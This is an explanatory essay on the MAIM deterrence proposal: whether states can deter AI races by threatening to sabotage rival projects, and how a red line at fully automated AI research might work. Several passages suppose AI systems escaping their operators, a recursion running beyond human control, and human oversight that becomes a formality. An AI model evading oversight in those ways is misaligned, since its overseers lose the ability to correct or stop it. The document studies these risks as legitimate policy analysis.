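# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence by sabotage and the problem of gradual risk

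## The proposal and the deterrence ideas behind it

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed system of deterrence between states that develop advanced artificial intelligence. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain a commanding lead in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, with methods ranging from tampering with software to, at the extreme, missile strikes on datacenters. That expectation is supposed to keep states from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea and modelled its name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking one another because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that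 supplies training data for AI systems.

The deterrence proposed in "Superintelligence Strategy" is aimed mainly at a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper combines deterrence with nonproliferation, which keeps AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which includes making chips domestically. It contrasts this strategy with three existing proposals. It dismisses a hands-off policy as incoherent from a security standpoint. It argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. It also argues that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be visible from satellites, and that China would not wait quietly for it to finish. MAIM keeps the moratorium's aim of delay and adds a threat of force, which the paper considers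 necessary for states to honour a treaty.

### The argument as a set of premises

The case of Hendrycks and colleagues comes down to five steps:

1. A rival that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it threatens the survival of other states.
2. A rival that builds superintelligence and loses control of it threatens everyone's survival, its own included.
3. Advanced AI projects are easy to disable and hard to protect.
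4. States that see their survival at stake will therefore threaten to disable such a project, and will do it if they must.
5. A would-be monopolist who expects this will hold back.

States would fear a rival's controlled superintelligence because it could give the rival what the authors call a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed states could not resist. They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", where new weapons such as a crippling cyberweapon let a state subdue others without touching their nuclear deterrent. A monopoly would threaten the deterrent too, because AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers, or design a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. States would fear an uncontrolled superintelligence because of how fast AIs might improve their successors once humans leave the research to them. Both outcomes endanger the rival,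 so a government can conclude that it should intervene without first deciding whether superintelligence is controllable.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the premise about domination, pointing out that no country may ever get far enough ahead. They put China about six months behind the United States over 2022–2025, with capabilities advancing at a manageable pace. A country that falls behind might steal the leader's model, and it could probably harden its nuclear forces enough to keep a second strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a few months could be decisive if the leader hands its research to AIs and progress accelerates sharply. A defender of the paper who commented beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article made the same point, but conceded that states would have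 less reason to sabotage anyone if they were confident that the gap would stay small throughout. The premise therefore depends a good deal on a sharp acceleration, or at least on the fear of one.

The evidence that AI projects are vulnerable is more concrete. Above-ground datacenters currently have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying them would make construction take three to five times as long and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal insiders could still get in. Training an AI model is also unpredictable, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But critics expect such attacks to do much less harm to a determined programme than Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

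The last two steps are about what governments prefer, which Wildeford and Delaney spell out more fully than the original paper does. Taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival, they note that a standoff requires China to prefer a risk of war to American domination, and the United States to prefer giving up some AI development to war with China. Hendrycks and colleagues support the claim about the United States with a decision tree for a superintelligence project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Its branches end in a crushed China, a crushed United States, human extinction or severe escalation, and they regard escalation as the typical result.

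### What the authors describe and what they recommend

The proposal makes a descriptive claim, that AI powers are already vulnerable to sabotage by one another and are deterred as a result, and a normative claim, that states should maintain this condition and set rules for it. Wildeford and Delaney criticize the proposal for blurring the two claims, and the commenter who defended the paper agreed that it could have been clearer.

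The descriptive claim varies in strength. Hendrycks and colleagues write in their abstract that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but in their appendix they call it a dynamic that "may soon exist". In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay that makes the same argument, MAIM becomes the default regime as nations recognize the possibility. Hendrycks was more cautious still in the interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), where he explained that he was describing where the world might be later and was not reporting current Chinese thinking.

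The cautious version is easier to defend. A month after the paper appeared, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of the dangers of superintelligence, published a critique by David Abecassis, *Refining MAIM* (2025). Abecassis credits the paper with framing the strategic problem correctly, but asks why, if states already have these incentives, nobody observes threats or sabotage against AI projects beyond export controls. The original paper also says that deterrence requires states to "collectively recognize" their situation. Vulnerable datacenters and worried rivals do not deter anyone without that recognition.

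The recommendations aim to keep the threat from ending in war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their datacenters, much as the superpowers agreed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their defences so that each stayed exposed to the other. They also want datacenters built far from cities, a common understanding of which kinds of sabotage count as more severe, and inspections that let a rival tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. They deny that they advocate attacks on foreign AI facilities, and compare themselves to the analysts who described MAD without wishing for nuclear war. The comparison is fair as far as attacks are concerned, but they also urge states to expand their stock of cyberattacks against AI projects, which goes well beyond description.

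Under the proposal, the standoff is meant to gain time but not to last for decades. States that want the benefits of better AI would accept more transparency to lower the risk of sabotage, and growing wealth would ease relations between them. Eventually, a slow, multilaterally supervised programme of AI-run research would build superintelligence under agreed terms for sharing the gains.

### Denial and punishment, prevention and preemption

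Strategists divide deterrent threats into two kinds. Schaub (2009) gives the division in terms of expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. A state deciding whether to defy a threat compares the expected value of defiance with that of compliance, and the threat works when defiance comes out worse. Deterrence by denial reduces what defiance can be expected to bring. Deterrence by punishment adds costs. In symbols, let *p* be the chance that a forbidden project succeeds, *B* the value of success, *C* the cost that others attach to the attempt, and *S* the value of holding back. Setting aside the project's own expense, the threat deters when

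*pB* − *C* < *S*.

Denial mainly affects *p*, and punishment mainly affects *C*. In MIRI's examples, arming an ally so that an invasion would probably fail is denial, while economic sanctions are punishment because they hurt the invader even if the invasion succeeds.

MAIM starts as deterrence by denial, because the sabotage targets the project itself. It can rely on denial alone only if the sabotage is effective enough. Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 1,000, failure nothing and holding back 100, and that the project has an even chance of success without interference. Sabotage that cuts the chance to one in twenty is enough to deter the attempt, which is then worth only 50. If sabotage only halves the chance, the attempt is still worth 250, and the deterrer must threaten an additional penalty of more than 150. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for threats against assets unrelated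 to AI, but as MIRI notes, such threats move the regime from denial to punishment. Theorists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate.

A state acts preemptively when it believes an attack on it is imminent, and preventively when it wants to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *The War of Fog*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial about the Bush administration's claims to a right of first strike, gives the standard examples: Israel's 1967 strike on Arab forces drawn up for battle was preemptive, and Japan's 1941 attack on a country that was not yet a threat to it was preventive. Preemption has some standing in international law, and prevention has far less.

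The proposal's defenders describe the sabotage as both preventive and preemptive. The original paper calls it "preventive", and its historical parallels fit that term: Bertrand Russell's call for nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja speak of preemption and compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear development. By the usual definitions that example is prevention too, because a weapons programme under way is not an imminent attack. Michael Mazarr, a deterrence scholar at the RAND Corporation, evidently also regards such threats as preventive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he offers restraint and resilience as an alternative to "threats of preventative war".

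Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. If they are right, a strike just before superintelligence arrives is preemptive, but someone has to be able to tell when superintelligence is that close.

### Seven conditions for successful deterrence

Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* (2020) says deterrence depends on three things: how strongly the aggressor is motivated, how clear the defender is about what it protects and what it will do, and whether the defender has the capability and will to act. Abecassis drew on that work for the more detailed checklist in the MIRI critique. In that checklist, the "deterrer" makes the threat, the "deterred" party receives it, and the red line is the act that triggers the response.

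1. The deterred party has no way to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The deterrer's capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. The deterrer's will to carry out the threat is credible.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the net gain that the deterred party could hope for.
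7. The deterred party responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

Taiwan is a familiar example of how the list applies. The United States wants to deter a large-scale Chinese attack on the island. Launching the attack would itself cross the line, and a fleet that large is hard to miss. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but the threat clearly includes military intervention and heavy economic damage. Analysts mostly argue over whether the United States would act on that threat and whether Beijing would find the consequences unacceptable.

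MAIM's red line is some form of "destabilizing AI project", a term the original paper does not define precisely. Hendrycks has since offered fully automated AI research as an example. The United States and China would each deter the other. Deterrence requires leaders to weigh the consequences of their actions, but they need not be perfectly rational, and their appetite for risk can vary widely.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

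The name MAIM echoes MAD, but its inventors now treat the comparison with some reserve, and Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he used the acronym largely as an allusion. Wildeford and Delaney took the comparison seriously and listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, building partly on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by three RAND scholars, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). They judged that MAIM lacks four of the features and that the other three are in doubt. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this is the wrong standard because nuclear deterrence promises retaliation after an attack, while MAIM disrupts a project before it succeeds. They argued that MAIM therefore needs neither an assured ability to strike back nor knowledge of who struck.

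The table sets the critics' verdicts beside an assessment of whether MAIM still needs each feature once one grants the reply.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | MAIM, as Wildeford and Delaney see it | Still needed if sabotage comes first? |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Lacking: gradual progress has no equivalent of a launch | Yes |
| A visible attack, with time to react | Lacking: states may hide projects, and outsiders cannot easily judge what an AI can do | Yes, and earlier |
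| Clear attribution | Lacking: attackers who use AI could disguise themselves | Not for disabling a project; partly for sending a warning |
| Forces that survive a first strike | In doubt | Mostly not |
| A response that reliably succeeds | In doubt: a state can rebuild datacenters or move its training elsewhere | Yes |
| Weapons that stay under control | In doubt: an AI might escape its operators | No: this danger is one of the reasons to intervene |
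| Shared understanding of the situation | Lacking so far | Yes |

The reply fully answers the point about second strikes. Wildeford and Delaney had in mind a war in which one state's AI attacks and the other's must respond, and MAIM is not about attacks by AIs. The reply also answers much of the point about attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even without knowing who would be responsible. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A training run that fails for no apparent reason does not give that warning, since the engineers may blame a bug.

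The reply makes MAIM's task harder on the remaining points. A nuclear power can wait for an unmistakable event before responding, but a state that means to act before an AI project succeeds has to judge unfinished work in a foreign laboratory and forecast where it will lead. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state may miss the signs of a rival's advance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and commit needless sabotage. Not relying on retaliation does not reduce either risk.

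Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM has less to achieve than MAD, which has helped prevent nuclear war for most of a century, even with its textbook assumptions under strain. MAIM would need to hold for some years, until states can move to a regime with proper verification. It can therefore be less reliable than MAD, but it still needs a usable trigger.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead draw on the Cold War for ways to make the AI ecosystem more resilient. They want to lower the danger of conflict by making disruption easier to ride out, whereas MAIM would have states stay exposed to sabotage.

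### Two pictures of how danger grows

To stop a project before it succeeds, a state needs to know when to act. On the threshold picture, danger jumps at an identifiable point, so a state can watch for that point and act there. The point that Hendrycks and colleagues name most clearly is the start of an intelligence recursion, in which AIs take over AI research completely. Much of the security world seems to think in similar terms. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes national security circles as regarding the American contest with China as a sprint to a clear finish line, the first artificial general intelligence. It proposes treating the contest as a marathon of spreading AI through the economy.

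On the gradual picture, danger rises in steps, none much worse than the one before. MIRI takes this view of AI research, expecting the speedup that the best models give researchers to grow smoothly. A rise that is gradual in this sense can still be fast and end in catastrophe.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a gradual danger they call erosion of control, in which firms and armies hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until it is no longer practical to switch the systems off. In their table of threats and responses, they address this danger with better forecasting and legal duties of loyalty for AI systems, and reserve MAIM for superweapons and for a recursion that escapes control. Their proposal faces a harder case if those dangers also arrive gradually, with a rival's lead widening a little with each new model and its research passing to AIs one task after another.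 A state might then have good reason to stop the advance as a whole, but no single step that it could threaten to answer with sabotage.

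## Fully automated AI research as the trigger

Hendrycks and colleagues define an intelligence recursion as fully autonomous AI research and development, in which AIs design their successors, and those successors design the next ones, without human researchers. AIs that write code or run experiments for human researchers do not count, however much time they save. Hendrycks and colleagues call the cycle an intelligence explosion if it keeps accelerating and does not level off early.

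### Why the authors single it out

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Its developer could copy it like any other software, and 10,000 copies would put in as many hours of work as a million human researchers. The paper's conclusion relies on a much smaller gain. Even if all this labour sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Assuming only a tenfold speedup leaves plenty of room for bottlenecks, since experiments need chips and take time to run, and a million researchers would often duplicate one another's work.

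Top human researchers are scarce by comparison. Tom Davidson, who studies such scenarios at the nonprofit Forethought Research, estimates in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the number driving the biggest innovations today may be only in the "double digits". In an earlier essay, Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner puts progress in algorithms at about half an order of magnitude a year, so developers get roughly three times as much out of the same chips each year. At that rate, a compressed decade of progress would increase what they get out of those chips by a factor of 100,000.

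A small lead could then become a very large one. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another and runs its research at ten times the normal pace for six months. It makes five years of ordinary progress while its rival makes six months, so its lead grows from six months to five years. This assumes that the rival neither steals the results nor starts a recursion of its own. The calculation also shows why the commenter who defends the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article calls an attempted recursion a "bid for dominance" in a way that other AI development might not be.

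The same speed makes a recursion hard for anyone to control. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the AIs in it to have wide freedom to design their successors, with very little human oversight. They conclude that even a country's allies would have grounds for alarm, because a loss of control would threaten them too. Allies would usually welcome a military build-up, but a recursion might add them to the states that want to intervene.

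Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments cannot dismiss this as speculation, because most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that a temporary lead could become durable once AI helps make smarter AI. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi calls a recursion "the obvious thing to do" for anyone seeking a monopoly, and adds that competitive pressure could push companies as well as states to accept the risk.

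### How the trigger became more definite

The threat of sabotage was not firmly tied to a recursion at first. In its chapter on deterrence, *Superintelligence Strategy* refers mostly to "destabilizing AI projects". It is more specific only in the appendix, where it rejects "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a marker and names fully autonomous AI research as a critical capability, alongside highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology.

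By April 2025 Hendrycks had gone further. In a post on X that MIRI quotes, he gave a "fleet of thousands of AIs" doing fully automated research as an example of a red line, and called it the most credible path to superintelligence. He expected this recursion to take months and thought rivals could detect and disrupt it. Another comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, written from the authors' side, makes the same claim and adds that red lines can change as states talk to one another.

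That comment also describes the recursion as an *application* of AI, whereas the appendix lists autonomous research as a *capability*. A company may own a model that can do AI research alone but never use it that way. Drawing the line at the activity lets states keep and sell very capable models, which suits a proposal meant to preserve the benefits of AI. A line drawn at the capability would come earlier and forbid much more.

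In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja argued that the recursion is a useful red line and that the original paper had already specified it. They think a rival state would clearly justify disruption if it had a huge fleet of AIs "fully autonomously engineering the next generation of AI". They call AGI a "vacuous" threshold, since a rival threatened over it would not know what to avoid.

The paper's table of threats and responses supports their account, since it lists deterrence as the response to a runaway recursion and other policies as the response to erosion of control. This division makes practical sense because a recursion needs large datacenters, which a rival can find and disable, whereas no foreign strike could reverse a change spread across a whole economy.

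But this division fits AI research poorly. A laboratory that hands its work to AIs one task at a time looks like a case of erosion until the last human leaves. It then becomes a recursion, and the recommended response changes from forecasting and legal duties to sabotage, even though the last task handed over may be no more important than the one before it.

### Three laboratories near the line

The trigger, as Hendrycks and Khoja state it, has three parts. There is no human in the loop, the AIs work in very large numbers, and they are building the next generation of AI. A project with all three at their extremes would be easy to classify. Now consider three invented laboratories, each running thousands of AI researchers at 100 times human pace:

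- At the **sign-off laboratory**, AIs do 95% of the work and humans approve it.
- At the **small-model laboratory**, AIs work entirely alone, but they train and study only small models.
- At the **two-week laboratory**, AIs work on the next frontier model and humans review the results every fortnight.

The sign-off laboratory strains the requirement that no human be in the loop. Taken literally, it is not running a recursion, because humans still approve the work. To see how fast it could go, let *h* be the share of the original working time that humans keep, and let the AIs do the rest *s* times as fast. If the two kinds of work cannot overlap, research speeds up by a factor of

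1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

If humans keep 5% of the work (*h*) and the rest runs 100 times faster (*s*), research speeds up about 17 times. A decade of progress would take roughly seven months, which is faster than the tenfold speedup that *Superintelligence Strategy* uses to explain why a recursion is so dangerous. Humans would have to keep about 9% of the original work to limit the speedup to tenfold. This estimate is rough, since a chip shortage might slow everything down and careful approval might take longer than 5% of the old working time. Even so, research could reach the kind of speed that *Superintelligence Strategy* warns about while humans are still involved.

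Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that human review slows a recursion, and they recommend it for that reason. At the end of the paper they look forward to a slow, supervised recursion, which implies that a recursion can include humans, although their definition says "fully autonomous". One could repair the definition by counting a recursion as fully autonomous unless its human reviewers understand the work and can stop it. Thezvi reads the paper in a similar way, counting control as lost when humans hold it nominally but cannot exercise it. The repaired definition would make the trigger more sensible but much harder to apply, because a foreign government would have to judge how good another country's reviewers are.

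At the small-model laboratory, it is unclear whether the AIs' work counts as work on the next generation. The AIs clearly do autonomous research, but the models they build pose no threat. The results could still be valuable, because developers often test ideas on small models before paying for a large one. If humans later use the AIs' best training recipe for a frontier model, the AIs will have done much of the work of designing their successor. It is unclear whether the laboratory crossed the line when the AIs found the recipe, when humans adopted it, or not at all.

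This laboratory also shows that "thousands of AIs" is ambiguous, since it could refer to the number of researchers or to the resources their project consumes. The number of researchers alone doesn't determine how much work they do, because 100 AIs at 100 times human speed do as much as 1,000 AIs at ten times human speed. A developer could therefore stay below a limit on copies by running fewer, faster ones.

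The two-week laboratory is a difficult case because it is unclear how long humans must be absent before they are out of the loop. At 100 times human pace, each AI would do nearly four years' work between reviews. With 10,000 copies, the reviewers would face about 38,000 researcher-years of work every two weeks and could check only a sample of it. If they came every day instead, each AI would still have done more than three months' work since the last visit.

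The gap between human reviews may be better measured in model generations than in days. If a new model takes three months to train, fortnightly reviewers can examine it several times before it replaces the old one, and can stop the training run or go back to an earlier model. If a new generation takes three days, four will have passed before anyone looks, and the models will already have been used to develop their successors. The same review schedule can therefore provide real oversight in one year and be a formality a few years later, even if the laboratory's rules don't change.

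### Other wordings, and what they would catch

Others have drawn the line on automated research differently. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that international scientists have called for a ban on AI systems improving themselves without explicit human involvement. This wording sets no minimum scale, so a single AI could cross the line. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark uses a capability test, which is whether an AI could plausibly build its own successor without human help. He puts the chance of reaching that point by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

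Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's threshold as the point where the company's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, which could happen with humans present throughout.

| Laboratory | Large fleet, next generation, no human in the loop | Self-improvement without human involvement | Clark's test: able to build a successor alone | Anthropic's line: two years' progress in one |
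|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Not crossed, if approval counts as taking part | Not crossed | Possibly crossed | Crossed, if approval is quick |
| Small-model | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly crossed | Crossed only if results carry over to large models |
| Two-week | Unclear | Unclear | Probably crossed | Probably crossed |

The sign-off laboratory is the most troubling case for MAIM because it could cross Anthropic's line by a wide margin without crossing Hendrycks's. Today's practice resembles a milder version of it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says outside assessors found that AI speeds up the company's research but cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

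### Two tests from deterrence theory

The first of MIRI's seven conditions for deterrence is that a state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. Here the unwanted action is gaining a lead that threatens other states, and a recursion is only one way to gain it. The sign-off laboratory is another, and a state might also develop a crippling cyberweapon with AIs that never work on their own successors. The trigger therefore fails the condition as MIRI states it.

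Hendrycks might answer that he only called a recursion the most credible path, and that blocking the most likely path is worthwhile. It would also block the fastest one. In the formula above, a laboratory whose humans keep 5% of the work can never speed up more than twentyfold, however good its AIs become, while one with no humans has no such limit. This is an advantage of the trigger. But a laboratory under that limit could still work at seventeen times the normal pace, which would hardly reassure a rival that was falling behind.

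The recursion improves most on "AGI" and "destabilizing AI projects" in meeting the third condition, that the deterrer can communicate the red line clearly. One government could explain it to another in a sentence, and both would recognise a huge fleet of AIs working alone for months as a clear case. But they could agree on the sentence and still disagree about whether it describes each of the three laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja accept some ambiguity and expect continuing talks to reduce it, much as court rulings clarify a word like "reasonable".

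Anthropic's experience suggests that disagreement can persist even with good access and friendly relations. The company wrote in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached its line. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then examined non-public data at the company's invitation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the line. Two rival governments would have less information and stronger reasons to interpret it in their own favour.

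### Whether the line comes too late

Abecassis makes a more basic objection in the MIRI critique. He argues that even if everyone could recognise a recursion, waiting until developers deploy AIs capable of one means reacting at the last possible moment. He borrows the idea of "breakout" distance from nuclear diplomacy, where it means how far a state with a permitted programme is from a bomb. He thinks this distance is extremely short for AI. A company may use autonomous AIs for ordinary software development, which nobody wants to ban, and soon afterwards use them to make a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. The deterrer would have to notice the change and respond faster than Abecassis thinks is practical.

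The obvious remedy is to move the line back, from the use of automated researchers to the development of models that would make them possible. Abecassis sees three difficulties:

- AI abilities advance together. A developer that wants a better programming model will probably also get a better AI researcher, so a line at research ability would catch ordinary commercial products.
- Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, even in a narrow field such as finding software vulnerabilities.
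- A model can improve a good deal after its main training, through further training or through software that helps it to use tools and carry out long tasks. A model that was below the line when inspectors tested it may later be above it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They add that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as the line, the inspections and other transparency measures that MAIM encourages would help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. On this view, the recursion is a starting point, and states can agree on finer restrictions once they can verify compliance.

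Abecassis had already argued that this order of events may be circular. In the original paper, the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. But the threat cannot work until a state can tell whether a rival has crossed the line, which may require inspections. He suggests that states could avoid this problem by threatening other assets, including ones unrelated to AI, though he regards this kind of coercion as unprecedented and expects states to resist it.

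There may be a less drastic way out of the circle Abecassis describes. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with espionage and develop into verification. If spies can detect a flagrant recursion, a state can threaten to sabotage it without any inspections, and a rival that wants to avoid a mistaken attack has a reason to let inspectors in.

This route works best against a developer whose activities already look like a recursion. The sign-off laboratory has less to gain from admitting inspectors, because it can point to its human reviewers and insist that it is far from the line. To cover that laboratory, states would need the earlier line before they had the inspections that are meant to make such a line possible. They would also have to decide where to draw it, which would be difficult because a laboratory in which AIs do 80% of the research may look much like one in which they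 do 75%.

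## Whether automated research arrives at a point or by degrees

Small steps in automation could still have abrupt consequences, because three separate quantities are changing: the share of research that AIs do, the speed at which AI improves, and the power that the improvement gives to whoever controls it (or the danger, if nobody does). Hendrycks and colleagues define a recursion by the share of research that AIs do, but rival states fear the power. A line at full automation works best if speed and power both jump at that point. They might jump earlier or later, or AIs might take over the last of the research without much happening.

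### Why the last tasks matter most

The formula for the sign-off laboratory connects share to speed. With *f* as the automated share of the work and *s* again as the AIs' speed on that share, the speedup is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

| Automated share (*f*) | AIs 10 times faster | AIs 100 times faster | AIs 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9 | 50 | 99 |
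| 100% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

Suppose AIs work at 100 times human pace and take over another tenth of the work each year. After eight years, research is less than five times as fast as it was at the start. It reaches about nine times the original speed in the ninth year and 100 times in the tenth. The automated share grows steadily, but anyone watching the speed would see slow growth for years and then a sudden jump.

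That result depends on the last tenth of the work being no harder to automate than the first. Suppose instead that the human share of the work halves every year, from 50% to 25% and then to about 12% and 6%. The speedup then goes from 2 to 4, 7 and 14, and no year stands out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, which is that AIs might help with only some parts of research because they lack "taste", a researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. If so, the last few per cent could take as long as everything before them.

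The table also shows that the step to full autonomy matters more when AIs are faster. Going from 99% to 100% automation makes little difference if AIs are ten times faster than humans, but it doubles the speed of research if they are 100 times faster and multiplies it a hundredfold if they are 10,000 times faster. The threshold picture therefore fits very fast AIs much better than moderately fast ones. One laboratory might remove its last human reviewers with hardly any effect, while a rival that does so a few years later, with faster AIs, might pull far ahead.

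### What the formula leaves out

Research needs chips as well as researchers, but the formula leaves out chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%. If waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of a project's time and the wait can't be shortened, even instantaneous AI researchers would speed the project up only fivefold, and the scenario in the bottom row of the table would never happen.

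The formula also assumes that people whose work AIs have taken over can help with what is left. A good programmer may be poor at choosing research directions, in which case the real speedup is smaller than the formula gives. On the other hand, laboratories would change how they work when code takes almost no effort to write. A team could try fifty ideas instead of arguing about which one to try, which would make the speedup larger. But fifty ideas need fifty experiments, so the shortage of chips would again limit the speedup.

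A lot therefore depends on how far more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that two of them tried to estimate this from changes in the relative price of researchers and chips, but the results were inconclusive. A proper test would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

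### When each improvement speeds up the next

In the formula, *s* is a fixed number, but it would keep rising in an intelligence explosion. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a feedback loop in AI software as the classic case. This loop needs no new chips, since better software gets more out of the ones a laboratory already has.

A feedback loop can still slow down. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* examines when a positive feedback loop leads to accelerating growth, with AI research as one example. The answer depends on what economists call the returns to research and development, here *r*. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain *r* by supposing that the number of researchers doubles. If software efficiency also doubles, *r* is 1, and if it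 quadruples, *r* is 2.

Now suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and count research cumulatively, so that each doubling of all the research done so far brings *r* doublings of software quality. Two things change each time the software gets twice as good:

- The next doubling takes more research than the last one did, by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), because the easier ideas have gone.
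- The same chips can do twice as much research per month, because the software is twice as efficient.

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before. The next table assumes the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
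|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 7.1 months | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 5.3 months | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 20 months |

If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates, and if it is below 1, progress slows even though no human is holding it back. A foreign government cannot observe *r*, and the laboratory can only infer it from past results. Early progress is hard to infer *r* from, because the second doubling differs by less than two months between a project with *r* at 0.8 and one with *r* at 1.2, and an ordinary delay in training could account for that.

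The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reject this inference because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AIs' ability to find them. So a rival could visibly cross Hendrycks's line and then progress more slowly.

Acceleration might sustain itself even while humans still do part of the research, because better AI speeds up the rest. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this with a reproduction number, similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. When the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement compound from one development cycle to the next. A project can pass that threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and the threshold isn't tied to a particular level of AI capability.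 Progress can also be rapid while the number stays below 1.

Danger does not jump at this threshold. Progress just above it looks almost the same as progress just below it, and the two paths take a while to separate.

### How long each round takes

Some versions of this model predict infinite progress by a definite date. With *r* at 2 and a first doubling of six months, every later doubling, however many there were, would fit into the following 15 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what such a prediction requires. (He also uses the letter *r*, but for the exponent in a growth equation. Both versions put the threshold at 1.)

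Ord points out that each round of a feedback loop takes time, because an AI has to find an improvement and somebody has to build it into the next system before that system can find another. He calls the length of one round the generation time. If it has a minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so total progress by that date is finite, however large the gains are. Infinite progress by a given date would require rounds that shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of the computers they ran on. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years.

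As Ord notes, nobody in the field seems to expect this literally, and he thinks generation times will stop shrinking well before they reach zero. The length of a round depends on what is being improved. An AI can redesign the software that surrounds it in seconds, though the gains would probably soon run out without changes to the model itself. Better pretraining (the long first stage of training a model) takes months to produce gains, and a new way of manufacturing chips could take decades. In the bottom row of the last table, software quality has to double in eight days, which a laboratory could not manage if it had to spend weeks training a model to benefit from each discovery.

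In the scenario Ord finds plausible, progress starts at the steady rate set by human researchers. As AIs take over, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, progress settles at a new, much faster steady rate and eventually levels off.

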